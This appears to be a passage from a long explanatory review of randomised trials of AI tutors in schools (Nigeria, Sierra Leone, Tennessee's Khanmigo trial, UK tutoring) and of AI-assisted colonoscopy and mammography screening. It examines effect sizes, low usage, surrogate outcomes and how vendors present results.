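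Pupils offered a place scored 0.31 SD higher than the comparison group on a paper test at the end of the programme. That test included questions about AI and computers, which the comparison group had little reason to study. The gain in English alone was 0.24 SD. Pupils offered a place also scored 0.21 SD higher on their school's English exam, which covered the whole year. The exam result is stronger evidence of learning because the programme's sessions did not follow that exam closely.

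The main weakness is that the programme provided up to 18 extra hours of supervised English study. The same hours with a teacher and a textbook might have worked as well or better.

Many pupils also missed the final test. Of those offered a place, 64% took it, compared with 50% of the comparison group. De Simone and colleagues report that the effect remains positive when they allow for this, but it is more sensitive to which schools they include. Without the largest school, which had about a third of the pupils, the overall gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is no longer significant at the usual level.

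The team also predicted that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. This assumes that every later session would help as much as the first twelve, which nobody has tested. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) records that its analysts successfully reran the study's calculations. That makes copying errors like those in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis less of a concern, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the comparison group.

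### Sierra Leone: AI in ordinary maths lessons

In Sierra Leone, pupils used AI during lessons they would have had anyway. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the education organisation Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. The others continued with ordinary lessons. Teachers of both groups received the same training.

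Each pair of pupils using Gemini shared a device. Their teacher set the lesson's goal, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards. Gemini mostly responded with guiding questions, and only 2% of its messages gave a direct solution. Oxford MeasurEd, an outside consultancy, designed the maths test and scored it without knowing who had used Gemini.

The Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Because they had started slightly behind, this estimate adjusts for earlier scores. Without the adjustment, the gain was 0.22 SD and not statistically significant.

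Pupils who were already good at maths gained much more. The estimated gain was about 0.45 SD for a pupil whose starting score was 1 SD above average and about 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below. Stronger pupils also gained more in Nigeria. An average gain can therefore hide a widening gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

An even sharper contrast, between year groups, appears only in an appendix to the report. Gemini raised scores by about 0.35 SD in Grade 8 and lowered them by 0.08 SD in Grade 7. Both the Grade 7 loss and the difference between the grades were statistically significant. But only 16 of the classes were in Grade 7, and standard methods tend to understate the uncertainty with so few classes. The result therefore doesn't prove that Gemini harms younger pupils, but it is a reason to test them separately.

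The report also estimates that completing the requested 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 SD. That calculation assumes that pupils who did fewer than 12 hours, even those who did 11, gained nothing. The same report estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which would add up to only about 0.19 SD over 12 hours.

Google sells Gemini and helped run the trial, so it has an interest in the result. Pre-registration and the outside test reduce the scope for bias but don't remove it.

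### Eedi: AI drafts checked by human tutors

The same Google team worked with Eedi, a company that runs an online maths platform, on *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Their seven-week trial compared AI with human tutors among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools.

When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 of them received a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly chose whether each chat was with a human tutor alone or with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and approved 76% with at most a tiny change.

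| Help received | Correct on a second try | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Immediate success again overstated what pupils had learned. When pupils retried the question they had just discussed, tutored pupils led those given hints by more than 25 points. On the next topic, before any new help, the lead was 4.5 points for pupils with human tutors and 10 for those with LearnLM.

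Eedi announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "Outperforms Human-Only Support". Pupils who received it did 5.5 points better on the next topic than those with human tutors only, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so the AI probably helped more, but the trial didn't establish that. The trial also didn't test AI alone. Tutors often stepped in to change the pace when LearnLM's repeated questions were frustrating a pupil, so a school that removed the tutors to save money might get a worse result.

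### Developers learning a new library

Adults can also finish a task with AI without learning much from it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial conducted through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In it, 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

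The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). With only 26 people in each group, the confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The largest gap was in questions about finding bugs. Developers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which was probably useful practice. Everyone had also been told to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged the AI group to copy code.

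In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. To prevent this, the researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

Those recordings also showed large differences among AI users. Twelve developers asked the assistant to explain concepts or code, and averaged about 70% on the quiz. Another twelve relied on it to write or debug their code, and averaged about 33%. The developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more skilled, so the gap does not show that asking for explanations prevents the harm. If that group would have averaged 80% without AI, using it lowered their scores too. Anthropic also warns that these patterns do not show cause and effect.

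In a University of Nottingham experiment described in the review of experiments, Franco and colleagues had 572 students study Esperanto with ChatGPT, with ChatGPT plus brief written advice on using it to learn, or with only a web browser. In an exam without AI, neither ChatGPT group differed significantly from the browser group, and the estimated effect for the group given advice was slightly negative. Advising people on how to use AI may help less than building a tool that doesn't give them the answer.

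### How the same effects can produce opposite averages

Suppose that an AI tutor has exactly the same effects in every school. It raises test scores by 0.3 SD for pupils who ask for explanations, and lowers them by 0.4 SD for pupils who copy answers. If a share *p* of pupils ask for explanations, the average effect is

*0.3 × p − 0.4 × (1 − p)*

| School | Ask for explanations | Copy answers | Average effect |
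|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | +0.16 SD |
| B | 54% | 46% | −0.02 SD |
| C | 40% | 60% | −0.12 SD |

Trials would correctly find that the tutor helps pupils on average in school A and harms them on average in school C. The average effect changes sign when 57% of pupils ask for explanations. A trial in school B would find no average effect, even though the tutor changed every pupil's score.

School B's shares come from surveys of college science and engineering students. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. The effects of 0.3 and −0.4 SD are invented.

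The year groups in Sierra Leone are a real example, if the estimates are right. Grade 8 gained 0.35 SD and Grade 7 lost 0.08, so the average effect would have been negative if fewer than about 18% of the pupils had been in Grade 8.

People can also move from one type to the other. In Sierra Leone, conversations in which pupils mainly sought solutions accounted for 25% of messages in the first week but only 5% over the whole trial. In Turkey, pupils with GPT Tutor were much less likely to ask for answers than those with GPT Base. A tool's design can therefore change its average effect by changing how people use it.

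To measure an AI tutor's effect on pupils who copy its answers and on those who don't, researchers need to identify likely copiers before the trial starts. Pupils in the comparison group don't have the tutor, so researchers can't see which of them would have copied. Comparing copiers with the whole comparison group therefore confuses the effect of copying with existing differences between pupils who copy and pupils who don't. A survey or a short trial session beforehand would let researchers compare likely copiers who get the tutor with likely copiers who don't.

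### Which explanations the trials can separate

| Trial | AI's role | Comparison group | Length | Effect on later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Gave answers on request | Same practice with textbooks | Four sessions | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Gave hints | Same practice with textbooks | Four sessions | −0.01 SD |
| De Simone and colleagues | Tutored pairs after school | No extra sessions | Six weeks | +0.24 SD (English) |
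| *Teaching with Gemini* | Tutored pairs in lessons | Ordinary lessons | Eight weeks | +0.26 SD |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Drafted messages for human tutors | Human tutors alone | Seven weeks | +5.5 points (not significant) |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote or explained code | Same tasks without AI | Up to 35 minutes | −0.74 SD |

The Turkish trial gives the clearest evidence about tutor design. Both AI groups used the same model at the same school and took the same exams, so the instructions given to the chatbot are the most likely reason for their different results. But GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had access to the correct solutions, and the trial cannot show how much each safeguard contributed.

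The Sierra Leone trial largely rules out extra lesson time as the explanation for its gain, but it cannot separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of everything that came with it, such as working in pairs, using a tablet and following a structured lesson plan. The researchers had told teachers not to use Gemini outside the designated lessons, but teachers said in focus groups that they prepared lessons with it, one of them "almost every blessed day". Some of the gain may therefore have come from better teaching.

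A tutor that gave hints made no difference in Turkey, while similar tools raised scores in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. This difference is harder to explain. The Turkish pupils used their tutor for much less time, and their comparison group did the same practice problems. The Turkish pupils also had more help elsewhere, since 62% had a private tutor and 77% had two parents with a college degree. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a chatbot may have helped more there. The subjects, ages and AI models also differed, and no trial has tested the same tutor in both kinds of school.

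These trials also don't show whether the gains or losses last, because they tested people at most a few weeks after they had used the AI. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of their skills, while randomly varying whether the AI provides answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. Such a study could separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of the AI's accuracy, which the Turkish trial combined. Running it in schools with different amounts of other support would also test whether AI tutors help most where teachers are scarce.

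## AI tutors that pupils seldom used

In one of the longest trials of an AI tutor so far, most pupils rarely used it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year test of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the maths practice website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Maths scores rose slightly. Khan Academy's founder has since promoted a figure for the gain about twice as large as the one the researchers put first. Both figures come from the same data but measure different things.

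### The Khanmigo trial

The schools gave pupils who were behind in maths a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, which set exercises to match each pupil's latest test results. Pupils could open Khanmigo by clicking a button beside the exercise. Like GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, it gave hints and asked questions but did not give the answers.

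The other year groups continued with their usual remedial lessons. Four of the 18 schools used no maths software in these lessons, four used only software, and ten combined software with other teaching, such as worksheets and small-group lessons. Programs such as Waggle and IXL set practice exercises but had no AI tutor. The trial therefore compares Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with the district's usual remedial lessons, and can't isolate what Khanmigo adds to Khan Academy.

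In the second year, assignment to Khan Academy raised scores on the district's regular maths test by 0.08 SD, with an interval from about 0.00 to 0.16. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.06 SD a year across both years, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. Pupils practised for about 11 hours in the second year and 6 in the first, which may explain the larger gain, but chance could easily produce a difference in gains of that size.

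Khan Academy also uses results from the same test to choose exercises, so its practice may prepare pupils better for that test than for others. Oreopoulos and Low registered the state's maths test, which Khan Academy does not use this way, as a second main outcome. Those results were not ready when they published in August 2026.

### How much of the gain came from AI

Of the 563 pupils with records in the second year, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

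About 39% of pupils' messages to Khanmigo were bare answers to its questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were requests for the answer or minimal replies such as "idk", and 9% were off-topic, including a request for an essay on the history of pizza. Only about 15% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The bare answers are hard to interpret, because even pupils who are thinking hard may reply briefly to a tutor's questions.

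The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. An earlier study of the site, which Oreopoulos and Low use as a benchmark, found a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice. At that rate, the 10.8 hours that pupils practised in the second year would raise scores by about 0.05 SD. The measured gain was 0.084 SD, which is within one standard error (0.041 SD) of that estimate.

The result can therefore be explained without any contribution from AI, though AI may still have contributed. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, writes that the trial found "no extra benefits from AI". This is too strong, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The benchmark study also found smaller gains per hour for weaker pupils, so 0.05 SD may be too high a prediction for a remedial class. The supervised daily sessions or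 the tutor could account for the rest of the gain.

### From the effect of assignment to the effect of use

The 0.08 SD estimate is the effect of assignment. It covers every pupil who entered the remedial programme in an assigned year group, including those who later left because their scores had improved. By the final term, about 40% had left. Over the second year, pupils in the assigned groups spent an average of 61% of their terms in the programme.

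Dividing by participation turns this into an effect of use. The general formula also allows for people in the comparison group who take part:

*effect of use = effect of assignment ÷ difference in participation*

The difference in participation is the rate in the assigned group minus the rate in the comparison group. Pupils in the comparison group averaged about nine seconds a week on Khan Academy, so their participation was effectively zero. The effect of a full year in the programme is then

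*0.084 ÷ (0.61 − 0) ≈ 0.14 SD*

If the comparison group had spent 11% of its terms in Khan Academy sessions, the divisor would have been 0.50 and the estimate 0.17 SD. Dividing also widens the confidence interval, which now runs from about 0.01 to 0.27, so the larger figure is no stronger evidence that the programme works.

The formula is valid only if assignment is random, doesn't make anyone participate less, and affects scores only through participation. The last condition is doubtful here, because pupils who left early may have continued to benefit. For example, a better grasp of fractions may have made their ordinary lessons easier. If a term after leaving were worth half as much as a term in the programme, the effect of a full year would be 0.084 ÷ (0.61 + 0.5 × 0.39) ≈ 0.10 SD. Oreopoulos and Low therefore call estimates from such a formula an upper bound if the benefits last.

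The answer also depends on what counts as use, which here means having a place in the sessions, whether or not the pupil ever wrote to Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low also divided the effect by the number of chats, which gave 0.04 SD for each additional chat per week. That figure includes everything pupils gained from practice, so it isn't a believable estimate of the effect of a conversation with Khanmigo.

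### Why Khan Academy prefers the larger figure

Oreopoulos and Low's abstract gives the effect of assignment first and then the 0.14 SD. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, reports both in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, but he calls 0.14 SD "the number I want to anchor on" and argues that the smaller figures understate the benefit. Khan Academy is a non-profit that charges districts about $15 per pupil per year for a licence. It did not design or run the trial.

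The 0.08 SD gain is the better guide for a district considering the switch, because some of its pupils will also leave the sessions during the year. The 0.14 SD gain is more relevant to a pupil who is likely to need them all year. Even the smaller gain may be good value at $15. Intensive human tutoring has a larger effect, which Oreopoulos and Low put at 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year, but it costs several thousand dollars per pupil.

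The researchers got 0.14 SD by scaling the effect of assignment, not, as Khan says, by isolating the pupils who stayed in the programme for the whole second year. They warn against comparing only those who stayed, because if Khan Academy works, it helps pupils improve enough to leave, and those who remain are the ones it has helped least. The data are consistent with this. Among all pupils in the trial, those assigned to Khan Academy started each term 0.04 SD behind the comparison group, which could be chance. Among those still in the programme, the gap was 0.09 SD and statistically significant.

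### The 5 percent problem

With most educational software, the pupils who use it longest may be the keenest or have the most committed teachers, whereas those who stay longest in a remedial programme tend to be struggling. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem*, in Education Next, found that studies of three maths programs, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, reported effects of 0.14 to 0.22 SD for pupils who used them as recommended, but very few pupils did. A Khan Academy study reported an effect of 0.26 SD, but only 4.7% of pupils reached the recommended 30 minutes a week.

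That study was *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, by Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill. It covered 181,359 pupils in 2020–21, before Khanmigo existed, and compared the 8,587 who practised for at least 30 minutes a week with those who practised for less than 15. The heavy users improved more in maths, but also in reading, which a maths program should hardly affect. Grimaldi and colleagues, who work for Khan Academy, took this as a sign of hidden differences between the groups, such as more help from parents. They subtracted the difference in reading from the difference in maths, which left 0.26 SD.

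Subtracting the reading difference can't remove advantages specific to maths. Teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57% of the variation in how much pupils used the program, so many heavy users probably had a maths teacher who set aside time for it. A teacher organised enough to do that may also teach maths better. In *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, a Khan Academy article about a later study, Yamkovenko acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate the effect of such tools from the effect of good teaching.

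Suppose 5% of pupils are keen enough to use a program as recommended, and even without it they would score 0.3 SD above their classmates. The program raises their scores by 0.1 SD and does nothing for anyone else. A comparison of users with non-users finds a difference of 0.4 SD, four times the true effect. In a randomised trial, both groups include keen pupils, so their head start cancels out. Being assigned the program raises scores by an average of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 SD, and dividing by the share of pupils who use it, 0.05, gives the correct 0.1 SD.

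Detecting an effect of 0.005 SD with 80% power takes about 16 ÷ 0.005² = 640,000 pupils in each group. When hardly anyone uses a tool, even a very large trial may be too small to measure how much it helps those who do.

| Reported effect | Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 SD (Oreopoulos and Low) | All pupils assigned to Khan Academy with all those not assigned | How much will scores rise if a district switches its remedial sessions? |
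| 0.14 SD (Oreopoulos and Low) | The same groups, scaled by participation | How much does a pupil gain from a full year in the sessions? |
| 0.26 SD (Grimaldi and colleagues) | Heavy users with light users | How much more did heavy users improve, for any reason that did not affect reading equally? |

The last figure, 0.26, is also on a different scale. Grimaldi and colleagues expressed it in standard deviations of pupils' growth over the year, which varies less than their scores do, so it would be smaller in the Tennessee trial's units.

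Even if the program caused the entire 0.26 SD gain, the average benefit across all pupils would be small. Another 9% of pupils practised for 15 to 29 minutes a week, with an estimated effect of 0.15 SD. If everyone else gained nothing, the average would be 0.047 × 0.26 + 0.089 × 0.15 ≈ 0.026 SD, a tenth of the headline figure.

Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* (2023) tried to deal with selection by comparing 102,446 pupils with themselves a year earlier. Those who increased their use improved more, by about 0.018 SD of growth for each extra hour. This comparison removes the influence of lasting traits such as talent, but not of changes such as a growing interest in maths. The result also implies a small benefit for most pupils, since use rose by an average of only 1.1 hours over the year.

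An evaluation in Utah found that at-risk pupils who used Amira, an AI reading tutor, did better than similar pupils who didn't. But only 249 of 8,036 at-risk pupils met the recommended time (Jacobson, 2026, *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*). The evaluators advised readers to keep the sample size in mind, and how those 249 pupils differed from the other 97% matters at least as much.

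### Two trials of an AI reading tutor

In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested whether human support would get pupils to use an AI reading tutor more. They ran one trial with 174 pupils in after-school programmes and another with 181 pupils during school hours. All the pupils were supposed to use the tutor for two 30-minute sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a small group with a helper. The helpers, who were after-school staff or older pupils, offered encouragement and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

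Among pupils assigned to work alone, 39% in the after-school trial and 47% in the school-hours trial never logged on. Including those pupils, average use was about 2 and 5 minutes a week, respectively. Pupils averaged 13 and 26 minutes in the weeks they logged on, but they logged on in only about four weeks of programmes that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. Those who used the tutor were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education.

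Helpers did not increase the share of pupils who ever logged on. They raised average use by 1 minute a week after school, which was not quite statistically significant, and by 4.4 minutes a week during school hours. Use rose even though only 15 minutes of each session was for the tutor and the rest was for conversation. Pupils with helpers also read 71% and 80% more stories in the two settings, but from a very low base.

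Reading scores did not improve in either trial. Over the whole programme, the helpers added only about 22 minutes of use after school and 98 minutes during school hours. If reading practice were as productive as maths practice was in Tennessee, the extra 98 minutes would raise scores by about 0.01 SD, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

These trials do not show whether the AI tutor works, because both groups had access to it. Robinson says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that "we never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out". The researchers also don't know why so many pupils seldom used the tutor. Some pupils may have found it dull, and some teachers may have assigned other work, which could have been just as useful.

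### Is low use a fault of the rollout?

Companies that sell AI tutors can reply that schools introduced them badly. Amira's leaders told Jacobson that earlier research shows AI tutoring can work when schools implement it well. The reading trials offer some support for this explanation. Pupils working alone averaged 18 minutes a week at one small school and 3 minutes at the other school in the same district.

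Schools can also get pupils to practise much more. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (2026), Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal report that supervised support in India raised use of Khan Academy from 7 to 47 minutes a week and raised maths scores by almost half a standard deviation. The Tennessee schools got pupils to practise for about 30 minutes a week, but mostly failed to get them to consult the AI tutor.

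Khan Academy has tried to fix this by redesigning Khanmigo. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* acknowledges that only about 15% of pupils with access engage with the tutor, and describes a new version that offers help without waiting for a question. The Tennessee trial ended before districts received this version, so the trial's results may not apply to it. But making the tutor more visible may not be enough. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise in January 2026, during the trial, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

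A more thorough redesign had better results in the same district. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils to a maths practice program with or without an AI tutor. Chalkbeat reports that the tutor appeared without pupils having to ask for it. Some pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, which gave them a reason to understand the tutor's help.

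Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly but were more likely to answer correctly on their next attempt after a mistake. Among pupils who needed three correct answers in a row, those with AI scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the material from the first exercise. That difference was only marginally significant and followed a single class period of practice. But because this trial compared the same program with and without AI, it is better evidence than the Khanmigo trial that an AI tutor can add some benefit to practice software.

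Low use may therefore be partly fixable, but a school can't assume it will do better than the schools in these trials. A vendor that believes a better rollout would solve the problem can test this by randomly assigning schools to that rollout and reporting the results for every pupil, including those who never log on.

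## AI in cancer screening: finding more disease and improving health

Most trials of AI tutors tested what pupils had learned, but trials of medical AI often measure only whether doctors found or missed something, which leaves open whether patients become healthier. Dozens of trials show that AI helps doctors find more growths in the bowel, yet three guideline panels that relied on largely the same trials reached three different conclusions about using it.

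### Colonoscopy: more polyps, most of them small

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes polyps, which are growths on its lining. Bowel cancer usually starts in a type of polyp called an adenoma, so removing adenomas can prevent it. AI systems analyse the video as the doctor works and mark possible polyps on the screen.

In *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues summarise 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a relative increase of 21% (interval 15% to 28%). In six smaller trials, doctors examined each patient twice in a row to see what the first examination had missed. They had missed 16% of adenomas with AI and 35% without it.

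Most of the extra adenomas were smaller than 10 mm, and larger ones are the most likely to become cancer. AI added 0.22 adenomas per colonoscopy, but only 0.01 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind (interval −0.01 to 0.02). About one in 20 of the extra adenomas was therefore advanced, compared with nearly one in five of those that doctors found without AI. This comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of trials. The share of patients with any advanced growth, a broader measure, rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, a statistically significant increase. Doctors using AI also found polyps with no potential to become cancer in more patients, 34.0% instead of 28.8%.

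Not every trial shows a clear gain in detection. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients when they used AI and 37.7% when they did not. With only 497 patients, the interval for that difference runs from about 8 points fewer to 9 points more. The result is therefore compatible with no gain, but also, barely, with the 8-point gain in the pooled trials.

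*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 1,356 people in Taiwan, at hospitals where doctors already found many adenomas. AI was no worse than ordinary colonoscopy by the trial's standard. Detection rose significantly only among people with a positive stool test, and the gain came from tiny adenomas. Finding these also meant patients needed more frequent follow-up.

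The choice of product may matter too. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and estimated gains in adenoma detection of 15%, 18% and 26% for three commercial systems. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so the real differences between the products may be smaller.

### When a surrogate outcome can stand in for health

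None of the 44 trials measured whether patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it. They used adenoma detection as a surrogate outcome, a measure that is quick to collect and stands in for the outcome that matters.

A surrogate can correlate with health without being a reliable measure of it. Finding more adenomas is a good stand-in for preventing cancers if removing adenomas prevents cancer, if the extra adenomas are about as dangerous as those in the studies that established the link, and if AI has no other important effects on health. The first condition is the best supported. The second is doubtful because the extra adenomas found with AI are mostly small.

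The evidence linking adenoma detection to bowel cancer also comes from comparing doctors, and patients of doctors who find few adenomas have a higher risk of the cancer afterwards. But doctors who find many may also remove polyps more completely or insist on better bowel preparation. AI can raise a doctor's detection rate without changing these habits, so it may prevent fewer cancers than one would expect from comparing doctors.

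### Three guidelines from the same trials

In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) makes no recommendation for or against AI. It calls adenoma detection "an important surrogate outcome" but has very little confidence in the evidence on cancer and deaths. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the AGA reviewed the data with a guideline programme of the medical journal BMJ.

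The BMJ panel nevertheless made a weak recommendation against routine use, meaning that well-informed patients could reasonably choose otherwise (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). Bretthauer and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), used the BMJ panel's evidence but made a weak recommendation in favour, by 13 votes to 6.

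Because no trial had measured cancers, the BMJ panel commissioned a simulation of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69:

| Over 10 years, per 10,000 people | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

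If the central estimates are right, about 58 more people need follow-up for every cancer that AI prevents. The increase in follow-up is also much more certain than the reduction in cancer. The simulation takes its link between detection and cancer from observational data, so it assumes that detecting more disease prevents cancer and cannot test whether it does.

The panels disagreed mainly about how to weigh these figures. The BMJ panel gave more weight to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and unnecessary treatment, while most of the ESGE panel prioritized the chance of avoiding cancer. The BMJ panel included three patient representatives, while ESGE chose its panel from its own members and let only those without financial interests in AI products vote. The BMJ guideline also covers people who have a colonoscopy because of symptoms, whereas ESGE's advice does not.

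Another trial of adenoma detection would do little to settle this. A trial that tracked whether patients developed cancer would help much more, but it would take many years. It would be quicker to ask patients what they want from AI in colonoscopy. According to Bretthauer and colleagues, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies on that question, and both panels had to guess.

Some health services also have to decide whether AI is worth its price. SHTG's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted lower gastrointestinal (GI) endoscopy* (2025), a Scottish assessment, reports that a Welsh agency judged AI-assisted colonoscopy cost-effective. Any estimate of cost-effectiveness depends on how many cancers the extra detection prevents, which nobody has measured directly.

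### The MASAI trial of mammography

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram (breast X-ray), and many countries have too few radiologists. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe its design and first full results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

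Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women's mammograms to reading with or without AI. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those scored 8 or higher. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

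The developers had calibrated the AI so that about a tenth of mammograms would score 10. With two readings for those and one for the rest, the expected average was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a 45% reduction. The measured reduction of 44% followed almost entirely from this design, so the main question was whether one radiologist with AI would miss cancers that two radiologists would have found.

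Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, an increase of 29% (interval 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

Other studies also found increases, but of different sizes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one study in which detection rose by 4% when AI replaced one of two radiologists, and a Korean study in which it rose by 14% when AI assisted a single radiologist. The review pools these with MASAI and finds a 13% increase, with an interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase, but advises against using that average because the studies addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports increases of 17–18% in routine screening in Denmark and Germany. Those studies were not randomised, but they suggest that MASAI's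 result was not unique to four Swedish clinics.

### How overdiagnosis breaks the link

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and the woman may have surgery or radiotherapy without benefiting from it. Doctors usually can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly everyone whose cancer they find.

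In an invented example, AI raises detection among 10,000 women from 50 cancers to 64, about the same increase as in MASAI, without preventing any deaths:

| Per 10,000 women | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening** | **50** | **64** |
| Would never have caused symptoms | 5 | 13 |
| Just as treatable if found at the next screening | 30 | 36 |
| Curable only because screening found them now | 8 | 8 |
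| Fatal despite treatment | 7 | 7 |
| **Cancers that appear between screenings** | **18** | **18** |
| Fatal | 5 | 5 |
| **Total deaths** | **12** | **12** |

Of the 14 extra cancers, eight were harmless and six could have been found later with the same outcome. None of the 14 women would have died of the disease, so including them raises the survival rate among women whose cancer was found at screening from 43 of 50 (86%) to 57 of 64 (89%). A hospital could therefore report more cancers found and better survival even though no one lived longer.

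Now suppose that two of the 14 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared between screenings and been fatal, and that early treatment cures them. Deaths fall from 12 to 10, and cancers that appear between screenings fall from 18 to 16. Screening finds 64 cancers in both versions, so we can't tell from that count whether the system is useless or prevents a sixth of the deaths.

### What interval cancers add

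Cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, known as interval cancers, generally have a poorer prognosis than those found at screening, as Medical Xpress' *First randomized trial finds AI-supported mammography screening is safe* (2023) explains. A cancer that never causes symptoms will rarely become an interval cancer, so finding more harmless cancers does little to reduce the number of interval cancers. Finding dangerous cancers in time does reduce it. The number of interval cancers is therefore a better measure of benefit than the number of cancers found, although it is still a surrogate for deaths.

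MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over about two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result narrowly met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not establish a reduction. Even so, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* said that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

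These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference of 11. Yet radiologists with AI had found 76 more cancers at screening. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers would have fallen by about 76. Both differences are uncertain, but most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after two years or not at all.

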